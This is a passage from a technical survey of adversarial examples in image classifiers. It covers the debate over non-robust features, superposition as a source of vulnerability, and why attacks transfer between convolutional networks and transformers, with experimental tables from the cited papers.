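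$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose each input has two values. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.01. After scaling, the first has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.995. The sign of the first value gives the right class 84% of the time, and the sign of the second almost always does. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.2, the first still has a robust usefulness of 0.57, but the second's falls to −0.995, because the attacker can turn 0.1 into −0.1.

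Standard training has every reason to rely on the second value. For bell-curve data like these, the best classifier weights each value by its class average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 1,000. Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against an $L_2$ attacker in effect replaces each variance $v$ with

$$\frac v2+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac v\lambda+\frac{v^2}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With $\lambda=10$, the weights become about 0.84 and 0.97, so the fragile value loses nearly all of its advantage. It also loses some of its predictive power, which is one proposed reason why adversarial training costs accuracy.

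### A training set stripped to robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. They first built a version of CIFAR-10 that was meant to keep only robust features:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image $x$ and a second, randomly chosen training image. Change the second by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to $x$.
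3. Give the result the label of $x$, and repeat for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images with standard training.

Any pattern that the robust network does not use comes from the randomly chosen image, so it is unrelated to the label. A comparison set was built in the same way from an undefended network.

| Training | Unmodified images | $L_2$ attack, 0.25 | $L_2$ attack, 0.5 |
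|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, set built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, set built from the undefended network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the training images therefore made a network with standard training considerably more robust, and this also worked for other architectures. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use this result to argue against any claim that a particular component of training causes vulnerability regardless of the data.

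Later tests found less robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang et al., 2023) applied AutoAttack to such a network and measured 19% robust accuracy at the $L_2$ budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only 12% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna et al., 2026) built a new version and measured 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

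Crawford and colleagues then tested what the network had learned from the supposedly robust images by using it to build a second training set with the same procedure. The new images looked like those built from an undefended network, with no visible trace of the labelled class. The network had apparently found fragile features in the robust images. They conclude that the features a network learns depend on how it processes its input as well as on the training set. This favours the view that fragility lies partly in the encoding rather than wholly in the patterns.

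### Training on wrong labels

For the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a different class as the target, used PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 to make an undefended network classify the image as that class, and labelled the altered image with it. For example, an ordinary-looking picture of a cat might be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images with the correct labels.

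In one version they chose the target class at random, and the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer", and the accuracy was 43.7%. On larger photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine classes, the two versions reached 87.9% and 64.4%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

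The version with fixed targets is more surprising, because both the perturbations and the visible content of the images predicted the training labels. A network that learned from the visible content would call a deer in the test set a "dog". The new network gave this shifted answer for only 16.2% of test images, far less often than it gave the correct one, so it had learned mostly from the perturbations.

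The perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the class in natural images. If they exploited only quirks of the attacked network, a second network could have learned those quirks from them, but this would not have helped it recognise unmodified photographs. Overfitting alone cannot easily explain such patterns. If separately trained networks learn the same patterns, that would also help to explain why attacks transfer between them.

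The result does not show how a network represents these patterns. Shamir and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the decision boundary, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations combine useful features whose directions overlap inside the network.

### How class information leaks through a perturbation

In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published replies to the paper. One objection was that the new network might be learning from faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version.

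Engstrom and colleagues explain the leak with the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack that can change the feature by at most 0.1 cannot reverse its sign. If the labels are random, the feature starts uncorrelated with them, and the attack slightly raises it in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it in every image labelled "dog". A network can learn from this small difference. With fixed targets, the images labelled "dog" are pictures of cats, so the feature is still about 0.9 in them, and a network that learned from it would label real cats as dogs.

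The same distinction appears in a very simple classifier. Take $n$ images $x_i$, centred on zero, with labels $y_i=\pm1$, and use the average of $y_ix_i$ as the weights. Call this average $m$. An attack of length $\epsilon$ towards a label $t_i$ adds $\epsilon\,t_i\,m/\|m\|$ to the image. A second classifier, trained in the same way on the attacked images and their new labels, has the weights

$$w'=\frac1n\sum_i t_i x_i+\epsilon\,\frac{m}{\|m\|}.$$

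With random labels, the first term averages out. For 50,000 images of length 28 its length is about 0.125, so a perturbation of 0.5 contributes four times as much, and the second classifier comes out close to the first. With enough images this works for any $\epsilon$, even if the difference between the classes is robust. If every label is reversed instead, the first term is $-m$, and

$$w'=\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{\|m\|}-1\Big)m .$$

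The second classifier is now right only if $\epsilon$ exceeds $\|m\|$, that is, if the attack can push the average image of one class past the midpoint between the classes. Success with reversed labels therefore requires a non-robust difference between the classes, so the 43.7% is better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

### Proofs for two-layer networks

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves that perturbations alone can contain enough class information for a new network to generalise, even if they change only a few pixels. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on inputs that are all perpendicular to each other. Except in certain regions of the input space, the new network's decision boundary matches that of a network trained on ordinary data.

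In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano and the same two colleagues removed the condition on the data. Their proof holds for any data distribution but needs a wide network. It also assumes two classes, ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons, training by gradient flow, and a last layer that keeps its starting weights. Under these assumptions, a network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labelled data.

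In this second proof, the new labels are random, so robust features can leak into the perturbations, as in the simple classifier above. The theorem therefore explains how a network can learn from the perturbations, but it does not show that the patterns are fragile. The networks are also much simpler than the ResNet-50 in the original experiment.

### Copying the attacked network

Eric Wallace offered another interpretation in *Distill*. The attack makes the first network output the new label for almost every image, so training on these labels teaches the second network to imitate the first. This is called distillation, and it can work even on meaningless inputs. For example, a linear classifier with $d$ weights can be reconstructed from its outputs on about $d+1$ random inputs. On this reading, the labels carry information about the attacked network, and the second network does well on real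 images because the first one did.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works between different architectures, so the second network can't be copying weights. They also argue that a deep network has far too much freedom to be reconstructed from its outputs on a limited set of arbitrary inputs, and cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. They accept that the first network passes its features on to the second, but regard this as a restatement of their own hypothesis, because the second network would do badly on natural images if the features it relied on were useless there.

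### Perturbations that teach nothing

The most important reply came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed adversarial examples that carry no usable features. An ordinary attack towards a target class $t$ lowers the attacked network's loss for that class. Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_i$ on the same task and looked for a perturbation that minimises

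$$L(f,x+\delta,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x+\delta,y).$$

The second term rewards perturbations that leave the other ten networks confident in the original class $y$, so a pattern that makes every network favor $t$ does not help. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on its target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. On a newly trained network, it succeeded only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

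Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. The table also includes a test in which Ilyas and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network instead of an undefended one. The shifted answer is the one a network would give if it had learned from the visible content.

| Perturbations | Correct answers on clean images | Shifted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, undefended network, $L_2$ 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
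| Ilyas and colleagues, robust network, $L_2$ 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD, $L_2$ 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, $L_2$ 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from the non-transferring perturbations, even though the attacked network agreed with nearly all of the labels. Agreement with the attacked network is therefore not enough to make the experiment work, which counts against imitation as a full explanation. However, the comparison is imperfect because the second term in the loss can also strengthen patterns of the original class, which would push the new network further towards the shifted answers.

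Ordinary PGD also gave mixed results. Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their own figures that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. In Nakkiran's $L_\infty$ experiment, networks relied more on the visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%, so which kind of feature they rely on more seems to depend on the attack.

Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no fragile direction. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to become very steep, the effect that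 Bubeck and Sellke's law describes.

Nakkiran's last objection was to the definition of a non-robust feature. If one corner pixel is black in every natural image, adding 1,000 times its brightness to any robust feature leaves the feature just as useful on natural images, but lets an attacker reverse it by brightening the corner. Every data distribution therefore has non-robust features under this definition. Goh had described similar mixtures. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows them, but argue that they can't explain the experiment with fixed targets. An attack on such a mixture would change only the useless part, and the new network would still learn the wrong classes from the robust part.

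Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's main result. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the other weaknesses would not make networks robust. The perturbations that failed to transfer were also the ones from which networks learned nothing, which Engstrom and colleagues saw as support for their view.

### Other kinds of learning

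A pattern that helps a network predict labels might be useless for anything else. Li and colleagues tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. After training each on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, they added a linear classifier and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on the original images.

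Across the four methods, including ordinary supervised learning, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Li and colleagues report 0.672 and 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of learning.

These features came from a supervised network, which might have favoured supervised learning. Li and colleagues therefore also extracted non-robust features from the other three kinds of network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%.

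| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked images | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set of features worked best for the method it came from, although the margin for masked images is tiny. This is good evidence that different training objectives pick out different fragile patterns, but weaker evidence that the patterns are not "real". Contrastive learning trains a network to ignore changes of colour and cropping, which may destroy faint patterns, and a model that reconstructs pixels gains little from a pattern that barely changes the pixels. Either could discard a pattern that predicts the class well. Li and colleagues also found that the gap between contrastive and supervised learning narrows when the attack leaves out parts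 of the contrastive method, including its image alterations.

### How much of the vulnerability these patterns explain

We can be confident that ordinary attacks often add patterns that predict the target class in natural images, but much less confident that such patterns cause most of the vulnerability. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues tried to measure their share. For each successful attack on a ResNet-50, they compared the average output of four other networks, trained in the same way from different random weights, on the clean and the attacked image. They divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the attack also changes the class the other networks predict, and a value near 0 means that it affects only the attacked network. They call examples with values near 0 adversarial bugs.

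Values below 0.10 count as bugs in the table. The table also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly.

| $L_\infty$ budget | Standard training: robust accuracy, bugs among successful attacks | SAM: robust accuracy, bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5%, 64.3% | 79.1%, 27.8% |
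| 3/255 | 3.7%, 39.6% | 7.5%, 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7%, 14.5% | 0.7%, 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7%, 0.2% | 0.6%, 0.2% |

At the usual budget of 8 levels, almost every successful attack also changed the other networks' outputs. But PGD keeps raising the target's score after the image has crossed the decision boundary, until the budget runs out. An image on which a one-level bug is enough to fool the network will therefore count as feature-based at 8 levels. Nakkiran's attack fooled a network on nearly every image at this budget with perturbations that hardly ever transferred, so a network could be just as vulnerable on the benchmark even if no attack used shared features.

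The comparison with SAM suggests that the two weaknesses are at least partly separate. SAM reduced the share of bugs when only small changes were allowed, but the average change needed to alter similar networks' predictions stayed at about 3.3 brightness levels. Adversarial training raised it to about 13. Bugs are also less stable. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label, compared with 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method. Of the latter, 85.7% returned to their original class.

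The measure depends on the cut-off of 0.10, and Crawford and colleagues think that real examples lie on a continuum between the two kinds. The measure also can't distinguish a pattern in the data from an artefact that all networks of the same design have in common. Crawford and colleagues tested only ResNets on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN, so the shares could be quite different for large modern models.

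### Why networks use fragile patterns

A fragile pattern's usefulness explains why a network might learn it, but not why the network relies on it when robust patterns are also available. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet standard training with any of the usual losses finds a fragile one. The fragile pattern adds nothing to accuracy in this task, so the classifier's reliance on it must come from how training selects among solutions.

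The amount of evidence that each kind of pattern provides may also affect which kind standard training prefers. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse data in which robust features are sparse and non-robust features are dense. A network that adds up evidence could gain more from many weak features than from a few strong ones. Li and Li prove that adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones. However, they assume the split into sparse and dense features, and showing whether it explains what standard training prefers would require measurements on real photographs.

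## Features that share directions inside the network

Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another. If so, its fragility must depend partly on how the network stores it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks become vulnerable to adversarial examples when their layers store more features than they have dimensions. A "feature" here is any property of the input that a layer represents, such as fur or a curved edge, whether or not it predicts the class.

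### More features than dimensions

A layer outputs a list of $m$ numbers, which we can treat as a point in $m$ dimensions. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction $v_i$ in this space. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$, the layer's output is

$$h=\sum_i a_i v_i .$$

A later layer can read feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$. If all the directions have length 1, it gets

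$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from every other feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $v_j$. At most $m$ directions can be perpendicular to each other in $m$ dimensions, so there is some interference in any layer with more than $m$ features.

Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features stored in a single number, $h=a_1-a_2$. The next layer uses a ReLU to recover the first feature as $\max(0,h)$ and the second as $\max(0,-h)$. Both results are correct unless both features are present, which happens in only 1 of 400 inputs if each appears independently in 5% of them. Without the ReLU, even the best linear readout misses half of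 each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements in small networks trained to compress a list of features and rebuild it. With five rare features and two dimensions, the features' directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon. A network kept only as many features as it had dimensions when the features were common or when it had no ReLU.

### Many small changes on one feature

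Without superposition, the rebuilt value of the first feature depends only on the original first feature, so the weights on the original features are $(1,0,0,0,\dots)$. Superposition adds small weights on the other features, giving something like $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small overlap, and an attacker can use every one of these weights.

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for the total squared overlap of $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions, $d(d-m)/m$. Here it is 400, spread over 9,900 ordered pairs, so the typical overlap is at least 0.2. Take a feature that is absent from the input and overlaps with each of the other 99 by 0.2 or −0.2. An attacker who moves each of those by 0.05, in whichever direction helps, shifts the reading by

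$$99\times0.2\times0.05=0.99 .$$

If features normally range from 0 to 1, the network now reads the absent feature as almost fully present. Changing the feature itself by 0.05 would have shifted the reading by only 0.05. Networks can learn a negative bias that cancels small amounts of interference. A bias of −0.2 would cancel the effect of any one other feature, but would still leave a reading of 0.79 here.

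Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why linear classifiers are vulnerable. Superposition adds a reason why the network gives weight to irrelevant features.

Overlap helps the attacker much less if the budget limits the perturbation's $L_2$ length. The weight vector in the example has length $\sqrt{1+99\times0.04}$, or about 2.2, so the best attack shifts the reading only 2.2 times as far as it would without overlap. For $d$ directions spread evenly in $m$ dimensions, this factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$. ResNet-18, a common image network, reads the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, so evenly spread overlap in its last layer would make such an attack only slightly easier, by a factor of 1.4.

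Earlier layers could contribute more. Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can exploit interference at every layer, because each layer passes its false readings on to the next. Ten layers with a factor of 2.2 each would multiply an attack's effect by more than 2,000, but only if the worst case occurred at every layer at once, which their experiments don't test.

### Varying superposition in small networks

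Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger attack. They trained 30 networks to rebuild 100 features from 20 hidden units, with each feature present in 100% to 10% of inputs, depending on the network. Rarer features led to more superposition. The attack added a little noise to the input, then took one gradient step, 10% as long as the average input, to make the rebuilt features as wrong as possible.

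Vulnerability rose with superposition except for one dip, where the features had formed pairs of opposites, as in $h=a_1-a_2$. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. It may occur because each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, and because that overlap is negative, so a ReLU removes the interference whenever the feature is absent.

Changing how often features appear also changes the data on which the attack runs. Gorton and Lewis think this would hide the effect rather than create it, since fewer active features should make a network harder to attack. They also compared standard and adversarial training on data with the same sparsity. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, the average overlap was about twice as large after standard training as after adversarial training.

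However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Robustness therefore can't depend only on the number of features per dimension, and Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are more robust than others. Elhage and colleagues had also found that adversarial training reduces superposition, but they had to train on attacks with 80% of the input's norm to remove it completely.

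Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the experiment with adversarial training and found that the robust networks drop more features. Elimadi then built data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which would connect the two explanations.

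The design of the data makes this result almost inevitable. When each feature is absent from 90% of inputs, a weak feature has a value of about 0.19 when present. The attack has a length of about 0.95, enough to imitate 25 weak features at once, and the network loses very little by ignoring them. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. When features were absent from 98% of inputs or more, both kinds of training kept every feature.

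### From arrangements to attacks

Stevinson and colleagues' linear network has to pick the class with the most evidence, so each of the overlapping directions represents a class. By their formula, the best perturbation for changing the network's answer from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to $v_i\cdot(v_2-v_1)$, where $v_i$ is the direction for class $i$.

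The paper illustrates this with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 points along $(1,0)$ and class 2 along $(0,1)$. If class 3 points along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, halfway between them, its product is zero and the attack doesn't change the evidence for that class. If class 3 points along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, its product is −1.41, compared with −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2, so the best attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than for either of the other two. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone does not determine the attack.

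PGD's perturbations closely matched this formula, even when Stevinson and colleagues added a ReLU to the output. But any gradient attack on a linear network would roughly follow it. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because a successful perturbation has to point at least partly towards the boundary.

Varying the overlap is a better test of whether superposition adds anything to ordinary linear sensitivity, since every network in the comparison is linear. The table shows how robust accuracy fell as more classes shared each hidden dimension:

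| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Linearity can't explain these differences. The number of classes can't either, because 10 classes in 5 dimensions gave 87.2%, while 8 classes in 2 dimensions gave only 11.1%. So in this task, crowding classes into too few dimensions makes a network vulnerable.

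Stevinson and colleagues proved that two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbations, because rotating all the directions together leaves every overlap unchanged. This result fits the rise in transfer between separate networks from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data made them arrange their classes more alike. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' overlaps was 0.18 with independent evidence, 0.47 with paired classes, and 0.92 when the data fixed the order of all the classes around a circle.

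In these networks, the directions that write evidence into the hidden layer nearly match those that read it out, so the table of overlaps is almost the same as the function from inputs to scores. Two networks with equal overlaps therefore compute nearly the same function, and an attack on one has to work on the other. The experiment adds a reason why separate networks learn the same function: correlations in the data leave them few other ways to arrange the classes.

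### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues also put a layer of 2 to 10 dimensions before the class scores of vision transformers. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, widening this layer from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. If this overlap caused most of the vulnerability, the wider networks should have been much more robust to the PGD attacks used, which had an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255.

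| Dimensions | Clean images | Common corruptions | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that adversarial vulnerability is not just a side effect of too little network capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images rose with capacity and accuracy under attack hardly did. But they are also evidence against overlap in the last layer as the main cause, because about 20% of correct answers survived the attack in the narrowest network and 15% in the widest, where most of the overlap had disappeared.

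The overlap predicted how attacks on the narrowest networks changed the scores of other classes, but partly because the layer had so few dimensions. The prediction assumes that the attack moves the layer's output from the original class's direction towards the target's. A successful attack can hardly do anything else in two dimensions, but it can succeed in many other ways in ten, where the prediction was much weaker.

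Overlap can also arise without an inserted layer. The same transformer normally has 384 dimensions before the class scores. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows how the attacks worked, but not whether the network became easier to fool.

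When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of other photographs, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its classes were arranged in a different random order in each run. This suggests a test of the transfer argument. If attacks transfer because networks share arrangements, they should transfer less well between these networks than between networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

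### Measuring superposition in large networks

Researchers can't yet set the level of superposition throughout a large trained network, and even measuring it is hard because nobody has a list of the network's features. Counting the neurons that respond to several features doesn't work, because a neuron can do so without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each align with a different neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and don't overlap.

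Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to one standard ResNet18 and three adversarially trained ones. These autoencoders learn a long list of candidate features and rebuild a layer's output from the few that are active on each input. With the same number of active features (8 or 32), they rebuilt the robust networks' outputs more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks activate fewer features at a time, which would make their outputs easier to rebuild from so few features even if no directions overlapped.

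They also counted active features in attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, but a single gradient-sign step raised it only to 128. The PGD result is what one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with another measure. They also train a sparse autoencoder, but then calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity and turn the shares into an effective number of features,

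$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activity and three others for 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues say a layer is in superposition when $F$ exceeds its number of neurons. In toy models, $F$ had a correlation of 0.94 with the known right answer.

Adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, the training should always reduce it. The effective number of features grew by up to a factor of two in networks that separated two classes, and fell by up to 60% in networks that separated ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers grew up to fourfold. The deep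 layers did not show this growth when the network was a quarter as wide.

These results may not contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18s had to separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. That task is hard for a network of this size, so under the pattern Bereska and colleagues found, adversarial training should reduce the number of features. The two measures also differ, because $F$ rises when a network spreads its activity more evenly, even if the directions overlap no more than before. $F$ also depends on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

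Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not that it is necessary, and the evidence from large networks doesn't show that it is. Bereska and colleagues propose changing the architecture to limit superposition and then measuring robustness. The narrow-layer experiment did this for the last layer of a vision transformer, where removing most of the overlap added almost no robustness. Repeating the experiment in earlier layers, without adversarial training and at equal accuracy, would show whether the overlap there matters more.

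## Why attacks carry over between models, and when they do not

A perturbation computed on one network often fools another trained from different random weights, and sometimes one with a different design. Attackers who can't see a target model's weights use this by computing the perturbation on a surrogate model of their own and then trying it on the target. Theorists can use both the cases where transfer works and the many where it fails to narrow down the possible causes of adversarial examples.

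### Early findings

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples also fooled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on a different part of the data. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found that different models often agree on the wrong class. They suggested that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with another's.

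Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested larger image networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Perturbations meant only to cause a mistake transferred easily. Those meant to produce a particular wrong class rarely produced that class in a second network, although they did so more often when designed against several surrogate networks at once.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single perturbation that changed a network's answer on most natural images and often worked on other networks too. No single perturbation could work on most images if the best attack on each one pointed in an unrelated direction, so the decision boundary must have a similar orientation near many different images. The perturbation that Frei and colleagues built from cluster centres is a simple example of a universal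 perturbation.

### What a transfer rate measures

Published transfer rates vary greatly, partly because the attacks differ. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. The table gives the share of images attacked using ResNet-50 that each network misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50, and ViT and Swin are transformers.

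| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Taking ten steps instead of one makes the attack far stronger on the surrogate but weaker on the other networks, because the extra steps overfit to details of ResNet-50 that the others lack. Momentum steadies the direction of the search by adding earlier gradients to the current one. OPS, the strongest attack of its kind in the comparison, also applies random transformations and perturbations while computing the gradient. Changing only the attack raises the transfer rate on ViT from 7.5% to 90.6%, so a low rate for one attack is weak evidence of how much two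 networks have in common.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that several newer attacks transfer less well than an older one. This had gone unnoticed because the inventors of the newer attacks compared them with weak alternatives or with attacks of a different kind. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them, since many studies keep fractional pixel values that such files can't store. They warn that newer published weights for ResNets are more robust than the old ones.

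Their success rate is also flawed because it counts every wrong answer, including those the target would have given without the attack. Most attacks appear to fool the adversarially trained target on roughly 40% of images, however well or badly they do elsewhere. When the attack has to produce a particular class, almost all of them have a success rate close to zero, so most of the 40% is probably mistakes the target would make without an attack.

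Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoided this by using only images that every network in the comparison classified correctly beforehand. They again attacked a standard ResNet-50 and averaged the results over three other standard networks:

| Attack | Any mistake, 16/255 | Any mistake, 4/255 | Demanded class, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
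| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

They conclude that the usual test overstates transfer, because a perturbation of 16 levels can damage an image so much that many networks fail without sharing any weakness. The drop at 4 levels doesn't prove this, since a shared weakness might also take more than 4 levels to exploit. The tests that required a specific wrong class are more informative. With 1,000 classes, general damage would almost never produce the required one, so OPS must have found something the networks have in common on at least a tenth of the images.

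### Convolutional networks and transformers

Attacks seem to transfer better from transformers to convolutional networks than the other way round. Among the attacks in the benchmark that modify the surrogate, the median success rate was 50% from ViT to ResNet-50 and 26% from ResNet-50 to ViT. The comparison is rough because the attacks from ViT were mostly designed for transformers.

Transfer also depends on the kind of perturbation. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) converted each image into the compressed code that an image generator uses, changed that code rather than the pixels by gradient descent, and decoded the result. This favours smooth changes over fine-grained noise. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled four transformers 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier attack they tested. On some convolutional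 targets, such as VGG-16, it did worse than the best earlier attacks.

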